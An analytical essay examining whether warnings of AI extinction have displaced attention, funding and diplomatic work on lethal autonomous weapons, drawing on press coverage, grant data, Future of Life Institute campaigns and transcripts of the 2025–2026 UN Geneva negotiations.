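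The hardware is the best-established part of the account of the Zaporizhzhia killings. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of modules from similar drones showed its Jetson Orin computer, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Nvidia had no reason to want its product in that story, so its confirmation is more credible than a Ukrainian official's. The chip alone doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, a claim that depends on code that Ukrainian experts examined.

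Claims that the attack was a "first" also vary. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, made the safer claim, telling reporters it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Moffett goes further, calling it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons "against civilians", while acknowledging that civilians were not the target.

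### Events, or the people who reveal them?

The Lavender and Minab stories suggest that military AI can be widely covered in the news without extinction warnings. The Lavender reports appeared almost a year after the 2023 wave of those warnings, and the Minab strike came months before the warnings of late summer 2026. By 24 March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) had reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

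Spring 2023 was the opposite case, with a wave of warnings but no major attack. The closest thing to a military incident was an officer's story in June about an AI drone that "killed" its operator in an American simulation, and the officer soon explained that it was only a thought experiment. Weapons searches were lower after the wave of warnings than before it. This is weak evidence against the idea that warnings alone draw people to the subject, because it comes from one noisy search series.

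But Minab is an imperfect test, because the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over autonomous weapons came to a head in the same days, and Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. An editor who ran a long piece on AI targeting in March 2026 may have been responding to the strike, the quarrel, or both. And since Anthropic is one of the companies that warn most loudly of catastrophe, we can't assume the quarrel was unrelated to those warnings.

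The claim that attention follows events also needs correcting, because several of these events went unnoticed as AI stories for weeks or months. The strike in Zaporizhzhia was public at once, but foreign readers learned that a machine might have picked the target only when The New York Times published its investigation seven weeks later. Meduza adds that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack, and that Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May. The ship incident stayed secret until somebody told CNN about it. To report such events as AI stories, journalists need either wreckage with a computer in it or a source willing to describe the software.

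Warnings could still matter by making editors and sources keener to publish. Much of the autumn reporting appeared within a few days. CNN published the ship story on 18 September, American media reported the Minab findings a day later, and on 20 and 21 September Jacobin and Moffett both used the Zaporizhzhia deaths to say that AI was already killing people. At the time, a resignation at Anthropic and calls from company heads to slow down were dominating talk about AI. This timing is hard to reconcile with warnings strongly displacing coverage of autonomous weapons, but the war with Iran and the Times investigation would probably have produced much of the coverage anyway.

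The two subjects can mix within one article, as in the AFP news agency version that The Straits Times ran. The first six paragraphs are about the ship. The last three are about the Anthropic resignation, another employee's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and President Trump's reluctance to restrain the technology. Some readers who came for the extinction warnings will have learned about the ship, though others may mostly remember the 10% estimate.

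Most of the systems that drew this attention are not autonomous weapons, so the coverage could be extensive without explaining what an autonomous weapon is. Lavender and Maven suggest targets to people, and the chatbot helped to write an intelligence report. Only the Zaporizhzhia drone selected a target after launch, if the Ukrainian account is right, and the Spectator's columnist thought that incident had received less coverage than hosepipe bans.

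A fairer test would count the articles published each week in a fixed set of newspapers, with separate totals for autonomous weapons, targeting software and extinction. The most useful weeks would have either a wave of warnings or a new incident, but not both. Weeks with both, like the third week of September 2026, would be of very little use.

### Money

Crowding out should be easiest to see in funding, because a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two causes, but funding also has the poorest records. Members of Stop Killer Robots such as Human Rights Watch have put their own staff to work on the campaign, so the coalition's accounts alone would understate what the movement spends. Nobody seems to have added up those costs by year and compared them with the growth in grants for AI safety. Some money would still be hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against both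 autonomous weapons and superintelligence, so a gift to it could count on either side.

Grunewald's grant data cover organisations that work on bias and other present harms. Two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, gave several of these organisations new grants in 2023. The yearly figures here spread each grant evenly over its term.

| Donor and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Per year | Grant in 2023 | Per year |
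|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $114,000 | $1.33 million over three years | $443,000 |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $333,000 | $1.1 million over two years | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $100,000 | $350,000 over two years | $175,000 |

The two Ford grants date from August 2023, after the warnings had spread, but MacArthur may have decided on its grant before the warnings. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, as Grunewald concedes, so these figures rule out only a sudden collapse in funding.

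The figures on search interest, news coverage and funding are even weaker evidence about weapons. Grunewald remarks that people concerned with AI's present harms pay little attention to military AI, and that some people worried about extinction have taken more interest in it. A foundation that gives more to research on biased algorithms does not help people who work on drones by doing so, and may leave them with less.

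How easily weapons campaigners could lose funding to AI safety probably depends on who funds them. A foreign ministry with a disarmament budget has little reason to move that money to research on superintelligence, which would usually belong to a different department. A technology philanthropist who wants AI to go well in general might well move it, or might start funding weapons work after becoming worried about AI for other reasons. The clearest evidence would come from donors who supported work on autonomous weapons before 2023 and then took up AI safety. If they cut the first to pay for the second, that would be clear displacement, even if total spending on both causes rose.

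The US Department of Defense spends billions on basic research that it expects to be useful in war, and it has no reason to spend less when people worry about extinction. If the editors of *Nature* were right about an arms race, it might spend more. Funding for autonomous weapons could therefore grow alongside funding for AI safety, while the campaign against the weapons gained nothing from either.

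## How have campaigns against autonomous weapons used catastrophic scenarios?

Campaigners were trying to ban autonomous weapons a decade before warnings of extinction became front-page news, and they started from the laws of war. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anybody built them. *Losing Humanity* argued that a machine would struggle to tell a civilian from a fighter and could not feel the pity that sometimes keeps a soldier from shooting. It also warned of an accountability gap, because courts would have nobody to punish fairly when a machine killed unlawfully, and of a lower threshold for using force, because leaders who no longer risked their own troops might go to war more readily. Bias against particular groups was not one of its main points.

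Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Several of them had worked for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and they would probably have started this campaign even if nobody had worried about superintelligence. Unlike the landmine campaign, which could show the public people who had lost legs, the new campaign opposed weapons that nobody had yet built, so it had no survivors to show. This is one reason imagined victims mattered so much to it.

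### The trouble with Terminators

Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey found that the label "killer robots" made almost no difference to public opinion. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading advocates and took part in the campaign's main events to see how science fiction affected their work.

Campaigners used films to draw attention to autonomous weapons. In February 2014, as a remake of *RoboCop* reached cinemas, the campaign's website carried an article called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" by Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign. In May, a week before governments held their first expert meeting on the weapons, Wareham wrote another under the headline "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Science fiction also filled journalists' coverage of the meeting, according to Good Authority's *The Skynet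 Factor*, although the campaigners who spoke to delegates from 87 countries made legal, moral and practical arguments.

The same films also made the campaigners easy to mock. In February 2013 Greg McNeal of Forbes accused them of "scare-mongering" with Hollywood archetypes. Carpenter thought this unfair. The campaigners had to get governments, armed forces and the public to take a "far-out" issue seriously, while opponents accused them of hyperbole to discredit them. Campaigners therefore had good reason to distance themselves from the films, and some allies did so explicitly. "We are not talking about Terminator," the AI professor Toby Walsh said in Intagliata's *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, explaining that the worry was about much simpler technologies already under development.

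Leading advocates have an interest in appearing sober to a researcher, so interviews alone would be weak evidence of how they campaign. But Carpenter also watched them at work, and Wareham's headlines show that they were willing to use a film when it suited them. The films fit their case poorly anyway, because the Terminator's makers lose control of it, while most of the arguments in *Losing Humanity* apply to a weapon that works as designed.

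### Slaughterbots

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, was founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. In July 2015 it published an open letter, which Walsh helped to organise, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with tens of thousands of other people. The signatories called autonomous weapons a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and warned of an arms race that would give terrorists and dictators cheap weapons, but they did not mention extinction.

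In November 2017, as the GGE met for the first time, the institute released the short film *Slaughterbots* and showed it at an event in Geneva hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The film, which millions watched, shows a company head demonstrating a tiny drone to an admiring audience. According to *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, the drone weighs about 100 grams, identifies a particular person, attaches itself to that person's head and explodes. Terrorists later send such drones to a university campus. At the end, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells viewers that the film only combines and shrinks existing technologies.

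Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, replied in IEEE Spectrum that December. He found the drone plausible but not the story. For the disaster to happen, governments would have to mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody could have an effective defence, and the drones would have to reach terrorists capable of a large coordinated attack. Russell and three colleagues defended the scenario in the same magazine a month later.

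In November 2020 the institute published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* on an online forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about extinction. Its guess is that a factory could make such drones for about $100 each. If half of them killed someone and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. The post puts the cost of a single nuclear warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after a programme costing billions. The drones needed to kill 100,000 people might fit in one shipping container.

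A commenter who had already written sceptical posts about the issue disputed this scenario. The commenter argued that drones that cheap fly only about 100 metres, and that consumer models with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres from the container. The explosions would be loud, warnings would spread by phone, and most people would be indoors or in cars. The commenter also thought hundreds of thousands of drones were far more than any terrorist group could order.

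Part of that reply is now out of date, since Russia and Ukraine build drones by the million. Scale is no longer an obstacle for a state, though it still is for terrorists. The post's price also looks too low, because the Nvidia computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each, without a motor or explosives. If a complete drone cost $800, the same arithmetic would give $3,200 per death and $320 million for 100,000 deaths, which is more than most warheads cost but well within an army's budget. Nobody has yet carried out an attack like the one in the film.

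Yet the institute now applies the film's title to real weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published on the day the Geneva conference ended, Max Tegmark said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". The drones in Zaporizhzhia did not hunt individuals by their faces, as the film's drones do. Using one word for both attaches the horror of a much larger imagined attack to a small, well-evidenced incident, and may leave people unimpressed when they learn what happened.

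### Persuading people who fear extinction

The 2020 post responded to scepticism that the institute had found in parts of the effective altruism movement about how much autonomous weapons mattered. It therefore had to argue that people who already cared about extinction should care about these weapons too.

One argument is that controlling autonomous weapons would be practice for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Both involve races in which each side neglects safety for fear of coming second, and in both the danger comes from incompetence in early versions and competence in later ones. Military powers would have to cooperate to control either. On this view, weapons are the easiest place to start, since most AI researchers and most of the public oppose them and few companies yet profit from them. The institute's policy statement,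 *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020), had already argued more bluntly that if states cannot avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, it is "nearly impossible" to see how they would avoid a reckless race towards AGI.

The commenter was doubtful because the treaty against landmines, a simple kind of autonomous weapon, does not seem to have taught anybody much about governing AGI. The commenter added that if the aim is to learn how to build machines that make life-and-death decisions safely, a ban would remove the chance to learn. The author answered that the treaty banning biological weapons was a better comparison, and that armies could still practise with defensive and non-lethal systems. The comparison with biological weapons seems sound, but it shows only that governments can agree to ban a weapon, and AGI is more than a weapon.

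The post also reports two arguments the author had heard for leaving the subject alone. One was that autonomous weapons are "somebody else's problem" and a poor use of limited effort. The other was that campaigning against them would annoy the US government and armed forces, so campaigners would lose influence on other matters. The author called this second argument pernicious and "terribly misguided". It nonetheless gives people who think that extinction is the main danger, and that preventing it requires the Pentagon's goodwill, a reason to keep quiet about drones. This is a clear way for concern about extinction to displace work on autonomous weapons, and it has little to do with press coverage or public attention. The post does not say how many people acted on this reasoning.

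### Which harms get left out

The original campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has developed a different vocabulary. Its website has separate pages on race, gender, young people, tech workers and "digital dehumanisation", the idea that technology devalues people by treating them as data. The table compares this language with the case Human Rights Watch made in 2012 and with the institute's warnings about swarms.

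| Way of talking | Accountability gap | Targeting bias | Lowered threshold for using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Courts have nobody to punish | Barely present | Leaders who risk no troops fight sooner |
| Digital dehumanisation | A person must stay in control of force | Machines reinforce racial and gender prejudice | One problem among many |
| Swarms and mass destruction | A moral error, but secondary | Attackers choose victims by ethnicity on purpose | Small clashes escalate, perhaps to nuclear war |

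Stop Killer Robots and the institute both talk about ethnicity, but Stop Killer Robots worries about mistakes from biased targeting, whereas the institute fears that somebody will deliberately tell a weapon to kill people of a certain age, gender, ethnicity or political leaning, and that the weapon will do it well. Better training data and sharper recognition would reduce those mistakes but make the drone in the film more dangerous. The 2020 post counts a better ability to tell targets apart as a possible advantage, because a careful army could program its weapons never to attack children, but warns that the same ability would make mass killing more tempting.

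Accountability gets the least weight. The post's author asks who is at fault when a weapon built to obey the laws of war breaks them, and whether a weapon should be able to refuse an illegal order. Both are good questions, and the second is rare in this debate. Armies would have to either accept machines that can disobey or give up the soldier who won't fire on a crowd. But the author writes that such concerns are "not foremost from the perspective of overall expected utility", meaning that they count for little when one ranks dangers by probable deaths, since a gap in responsibility kills nobody by itself. Jones's statement gives accountability more space, but mainly because of the precedent, on the grounds that a society that lets machines kill without a responsible human will find it hard to insist on one in courts and hospitals.

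The argument that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war gains the most from catastrophic language, and also changes the most when put in those terms. The post estimates that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people, and that the chance of one over the next few decades is between 0.5% and 20%. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its present value, the expected death toll would be between 500,000 and 150 million. The commenter weighed this against the soldiers and civilians whom the weapons might save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states, so cutting that number by a quarter would save some 650,000 lives in 30 years.

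Whether autonomous weapons save lives on balance then depends almost entirely on the estimate of nuclear risk. At the low end of the paper's figures, a relative increase of about 13% in the chance of nuclear war would cancel the 650,000 lives saved. At the high end, a relative increase of about 0.05% would be enough. Nobody can measure either change. The calculation also gives almost no weight to a strike like the American ones in Libya, although that is the kind of attack cheap, safe weapons are most likely to encourage.

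The commenter also doubted the mechanism. Governments go to war over national interests, so more precise weapons may not make them much more willing to fight, and a clash that destroys only machines gives leaders less to avenge. An incident in June 2019 gives this some support. Iran shot down an uncrewed American aircraft, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of a drone. But this is one case, and Iran may have fired more readily because nobody was on board.

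The concern that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war need not depend on calculations about nuclear war. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that more frequent wars could harm global stability even if the weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

The swarm vocabulary also affects which systems people notice. The 2020 post sets aside AI that identifies targets for people, which excludes Lavender and Maven, and treats weapons that attack crewed military vehicles as less worrying. The institute most wanted to prohibit weapons that kill people directly. The term "digital dehumanisation" fits Lavender very well, since the system turned people into entries on a list, but it is less useful for describing two fleets of machines that escalate a clash before an officer can intervene.

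### When the weapons themselves became "existential"

Campaigners and their allies were using the language of human survival well before 2023. After a disappointing UN meeting in November 2018, Wareham said that the "future of humanity" depended on a ban, in a campaign press release that the Future of Life Institute republished as *Handful of Countries* (2018). In June 2019, six public figures, four of them Nobel peace laureates, issued a manifesto in Normandy. Greminger, Matas and colleagues explain in *New Existential Risks to Human Civilization* that it called for saving humankind from an "apocalypse" and listed lethal autonomous weapons among the possible causes, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. A later Scientific American essay, *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, called autonomous weapons another "Destroyer of Worlds", borrowing the phrase that Robert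 Oppenheimer quoted about the atom bomb.

By 2026 the most prominent person speaking in catastrophic terms was Pope Leo XIV. On 14 May he told students in Rome that investment in AI and high-tech weapons was leading the world into a "spiral of annihilation", as Winfield and Santalucia (2026) report in *Pope Leo condemns use of AI warfare and the 'spiral of annihilation'*. He was describing the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, though the phrase sounds like a warning of extinction. National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo warns against AI war, tells students they are not algorithm* (2026) also quotes his demand that AI should not "remove responsibility from human choices", the problem known as the accountability gap.

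Eleven days later Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) about AI. He warned of weapons "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively", according to JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*, and said that AI "needs to be disarmed". He admitted that this was forceful but said the moment called for words capable of "awakening consciences", according to Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*.

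On 30 October Pope Leo urged the governments about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban, and wrote that a reliable system was worth more than a very powerful one with consequences nobody could foresee or control (Silverman, 2026). Silverman's article, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, also reports an August statement in which the heads of the UN and the ICRC said that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" and that governments were still designing weapons that "make it easier to wage war". Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the Vatican's paper for the conference warned that opposing algorithms might set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". The Vatican asked for a moratorium, with a specific prohibition on weapons that target human beings.

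The word "existential" comes from journalists and campaigners. An Associated Press report published by KSL, *Killer drones face a reckoning as UN conference of nations considers rules*, says that the Pope and others "framed the issue as an existential debate" about whether robots may kill and whether humans must keep control and remain accountable. That debate is about what people should allow, so someone could consider it the gravest moral question of the century and still put the chance of extinction at zero. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) says that Pope Francis addressed the "existential threat" of the weapons in 2024, but the words it quotes from him are "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

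Pope Leo's call for AI's disarmament followed warnings from within the AI industry, but those warnings are not evidence that fear of superintelligence moved him. *Disarm AI 'for Humanity's Sake,' Pope Says* (Mares, 2026) reports that Leo attributed the call to conversations with industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons. Those voices also spoke about algorithms that unfairly deny people healthcare or work. He presented the encyclical beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish). The Vatican had opposed autonomous weapons for years before he became Pope.

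### Shared people, divided letters

The two causes share people. Russell, who appears in *Slaughterbots*, signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had signed the weapons letter in 2015. Both also signed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. But signing a letter takes little time, so a 2025 signature doesn't show whether someone was still spending any time on the weapons issue.

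Cooperation between the organisations is better evidence. Wareham and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, Richard Moyes of Article 36, who coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and the campaigner Peter Asaro all appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. Campaigners also hosted the institute's film, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the institute's larger fears were harming them. They may still have disliked warnings of catastrophe from others. In 2023 Frederike Kaltheuner, also of Human Rights Watch, argued for concentrating on AI's known problems, but in 2026 the organisation was calling autonomous weapons an existential threat.

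The institute kept working on autonomous weapons after superintelligence became its best-known subject. It issued statements on Pope Francis's remarks about the weapons in June 2024 and on the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026. On 28 September 2026 it published an attack on the use of AI to build better AI, and on the same day reported on a New York forum where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations. The institute had sponsored the forum with six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former statesmen, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). In November it condemned Anthropic's work on self-improving AI three days before Tegmark condemned the outcome in Geneva. Its head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir, warned reporters that rules would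 be much harder to write once the weapons had been in use for years.

The institute's work is the best evidence in the campaign's history that fear of AI catastrophe has reinforced opposition to autonomous weapons. Its founders created it because they feared extreme risks, and it has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade partly because it sees them as a test for AGI. Without the fear of extreme risks, the staff post and the film would probably not exist.

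The institute's petitions suggest the opposite. In 2018 it organised a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, which more than 2,000 people and 160 organisations signed. Its two most famous appeals since then, the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, leave out autonomous weapons. The 2025 statement lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, so a clause on weapons would have fitted easily. Perhaps the organisers wanted a short text that people who disagree about military matters could all sign. If so, the institute gave up a chance to raise autonomous weapons with its largest audience in order to gain signatures against superintelligence. That is displacement on a small scale, even if its weapons staff worked as hard as before. A yearly breakdown of the institute's spending on each cause since 2015 would show whether its money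 shifted too.

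## What do the records of the UN talks in Geneva show?

Campaigners want governments to write rules, so the texts diplomats produce are a good measure of how much official attention each harm receives. By September 2026 the delegates in Geneva had agreed on measures for accountability and, it seems, on a short clause about bias. They had apparently agreed on nothing about the danger that autonomous weapons make governments more willing to use force. In a sample of speeches from six sittings in 2026, nobody mentioned extinction or superintelligence.

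### The principles of 2019

Governments spent the first five years of the talks working out what they could all accept, and in November 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans stay responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines. Anyone who develops or buys such weapons should also consider the risk that terrorists will get hold of them.

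Another principle is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, or treat it as human. The list includes no reasons, but an obvious one is that people who speak of a weapon "deciding" as a soldier does are close to blaming the weapon for what it did, an idea that Sparrow rejected. The principle also made science fiction awkward to use in the talks. After 2019, a delegate who warned of machines turning on their makers would have been straying from a text that the delegate's own government had endorsed.

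Films can also supply arguments against regulation by telling hopeful stories about autonomous weapons. *Machine Guardians* (2024), an article by Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode in Cooperation and Conflict, compares the first two Terminator films with the papers that the United States submitted to the Geneva talks between 2014 and 2022. In the second film, a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy. Watts and Bode found similar stories in the American papers, in which autonomous weapons keep people from harm, carry out human commands and strike more accurately than any human could.

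The resemblance counts against the idea that frightening stories dominate the official debate, because the stories in these papers were reassuring and came from the country with the most powerful armed forces. It does not show that the films influenced American officials, who could have made the same argument about accuracy without having seen them.

In May 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, the GGE agreed on its next substantial report. Its main conclusions, listed in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, do not depend on fears about superintelligence. The group concluded that states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, and that they should limit the weapons' types of targets and the duration and scope of their operations, and train the people who operate them.

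### Which weapons the text covers

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026 and wrote the rolling text as a basis for its discussions. Delegates first had to define what they were discussing. In September 2025 they argued for days over two words, Varella (2025) reported in *Make It or Break It* for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

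One disputed word was "lethal". China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States wanted to keep it, as did Russia and Ukraine, which were fighting each other with drones. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Switzerland and others thought it unnecessary, because the laws of war do not classify weapons by whether they kill and because death is an effect of a weapon rather than a feature of it. The same drone can blow up a propane tank and kill someone or no one, depending on who is nearby.

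Delegates also disagreed about the word "identify". Some used it to mean matching an object to a stored target profile, and others to mean creating the profile. Under the second meaning, a weapon would count as autonomous only if it could create its own target profile, which would exclude many existing systems. Varella suspected that some governments were prolonging these debates to delay negotiations.

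On 4 September 2026, the group settled on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components, operating together, that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. Aurel Sari calls the definition a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

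Sari worries most about the words "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated". Under the older wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new, looser wording, anything in a network of sensors and computers that can help find a target might count as part of the weapon. Governments might then have to review its legality under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which covers new weapons. On that reading, targeting software like Maven might need a review if it could feed data to an autonomous weapon, though a system in which a person launches every strike would still fall outside the definition.

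In den Bosch also recorded how the group understood a disputed exception, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. A weapon counts as autonomous if the people planning an attack give it a category of target and it selects which objects in that category to hit, but not if they pick out the particular enemy formation it strikes. The Zaporizhzhia drone probably counts as autonomous under both this test and the ICRC's definition.

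### Three harms in the rolling text

The December 2025 version of *Rolling text* (2025), by the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), had a separate section on accountability. It repeated the 2019 principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Under the text, states "must" ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command and have ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war. They "should" provide understandable controls, instructions and training.

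These clauses establish that somebody is legally responsible for a wrongful death, but not that blaming that person would be fair, which was Sparrow's question in 2007. Another clause in the draft does more to answer that question by prohibiting the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit. Officers who obey that rule should never face Sparrow's case of a machine whose choices no one could foresee, and it is fair to blame an officer for ignoring the rule.

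Accountability also depends on whether investigators can find out what a weapon did and why. The December text did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable". By 3 September 2026 the text had clauses on reliability, predictability and traceability, which Peru praised, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of that afternoon. Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three.

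A day and a half later, all four ideas had been deleted. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but it does not link each deletion to a government. In den Bosch had acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed language in the laws of war. Without traceability, an investigator may struggle to tell whether a programmer, a supplier or an officer caused a wrongful strike.

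Delegates also changed the wording on human control, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December text to "control and human judgment" in the final version. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach the word "human" to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had told the group in March that accountability means little unless people have meaningful control over the weapon. Turkey put on record that the new wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, and that every "must" in the text only restates duties that governments already have.

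The December draft had two sentences on bias. Under them, states should take measures to prevent and reduce, "as much as possible", both "unintended bias, including bias in data sets" and automation bias. The draft did not mention race, gender or any other group that errors might harm, and it had no provision for armies to measure error rates for different groups. Armenia and Peru supported the bias provisions on 3 September. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the losses of the final night, so they probably survived.

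Even so, the clause may have become weaker. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text dropped its references to design and development, the stage at which engineers choose the training data, where most bias arises. The word "unintended" also excludes a case the Future of Life Institute fears, in which someone deliberately programs a weapon to hunt an ethnic group. Using such a weapon on civilians would break the text's general ban on targeting them, but a weapon that disproportionately targeted enemy soldiers of one ethnicity would not obviously do so.

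The December text had no clause on the risk that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for using force. Its closest provisions would limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and make sure that people can switch it off. These might stop a small clash from growing by accident, but they would not make a government think harder before starting one. The clause is missing largely because the CCW belongs to the body of law that governs how people fight, while the UN Charter governs whether a state may use force. Governments had raised the problem at the UN General Assembly in New York, which can discuss any question of peace. In the preamble to their first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, they expressed concern that the weapons might lower the threshold for conflict and cause an arms race.

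| Harm | December 2025 text | Text of September 2026 | Who pushed and who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability gap | Section of its own, with duties to investigate | Measures on responsibility remain, but traceability and explainability, which had entered during 2026, are gone | Armenia, Cameroon, Peru and campaigners pushed. Russia and the US were among those who weakened the text |
| Targeting bias | Two sentences of advice | Probably still there, without references to design and development | Armenia, Peru and campaigners pushed. No open opponent in the sampled speeches |
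| Lowered threshold for using force | Nothing direct | No sign that anything entered | Nobody raised it in the sampled speeches |

The biggest deletion was a paragraph in the December draft saying that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. He explained that morning that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have (United Nations, 2026). Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines all regretted the removal.

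Armenia and India were also asking the group to deal with "diversion", which means weapons reaching people the seller did not intend to have them. The disaster in *Slaughterbots*, where terrorists obtain the drones, is a case of diversion. The clause that did most to address the film's scenario disappeared at the final session, and no delegate in the sample mentioned the film.

### What delegates talked about

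The United Nations publishes computer-generated transcripts of these meetings. They are not official records, and they contain mistakes. The table counts the speakers who raised each subject in roughly the first 24,000 characters of five transcripts, about half an hour of speech each, and in the whole of a short sitting on 4 September. It leaves out uses of "responsibility" unrelated to weapons, such as the chair's remark that delegates had a responsibility to finish on time.

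| Sitting in 2026 | Speakers in the sample | Responsibility or accountability | Bias | Escalation or threshold for force | Extinction, superintelligence or losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE, 2 March, opening | Chair, UN disarmament chief, Russia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GGE, 31 August, opening | Chair, UN disarmament chief, Russia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GGE, 3 September, morning | Chair, 11 states | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
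| GGE, 3 September, afternoon | Chair, 16 states | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GGE, 4 September | Chair, Turkey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparatory Committee for the review conference, September | Committee chair, In den Bosch, four states | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two sittings on 3 September are the most useful because 27 governments gave their first impressions of the whole draft. Three mentioned accountability and two mentioned bias. If those 27 were typical, probably no more than about one government in ten would have raised extinction in such a debate.

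However, delegates had little opportunity to do so. In den Bosch skipped general statements at both of the year's sessions and asked everyone to stick to the draft. At the March opening, he told delegates to avoid political statements unrelated to the subject, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript. Russia also said it would reopen the question of the meeting's rules if outside groups spoke beyond their competence or accused any state. It repeated these conditions at the August opening, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that meeting. These restrictions would have made it hard for an organisation to discuss a war between rival superintelligences.

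Campaigners and research institutes have more freedom at the side events, which they organise at lunch or before the day's session. The UN's disarmament office lists the side events held at the two 2026 sessions (UNODA, 2026). Topics included military procurement, the application of the laws of war, investors, and human rights concerns that the text had left out. One event compared human control under the European and South Korean AI laws. None of the titles or descriptions mentions extinction or superintelligence.

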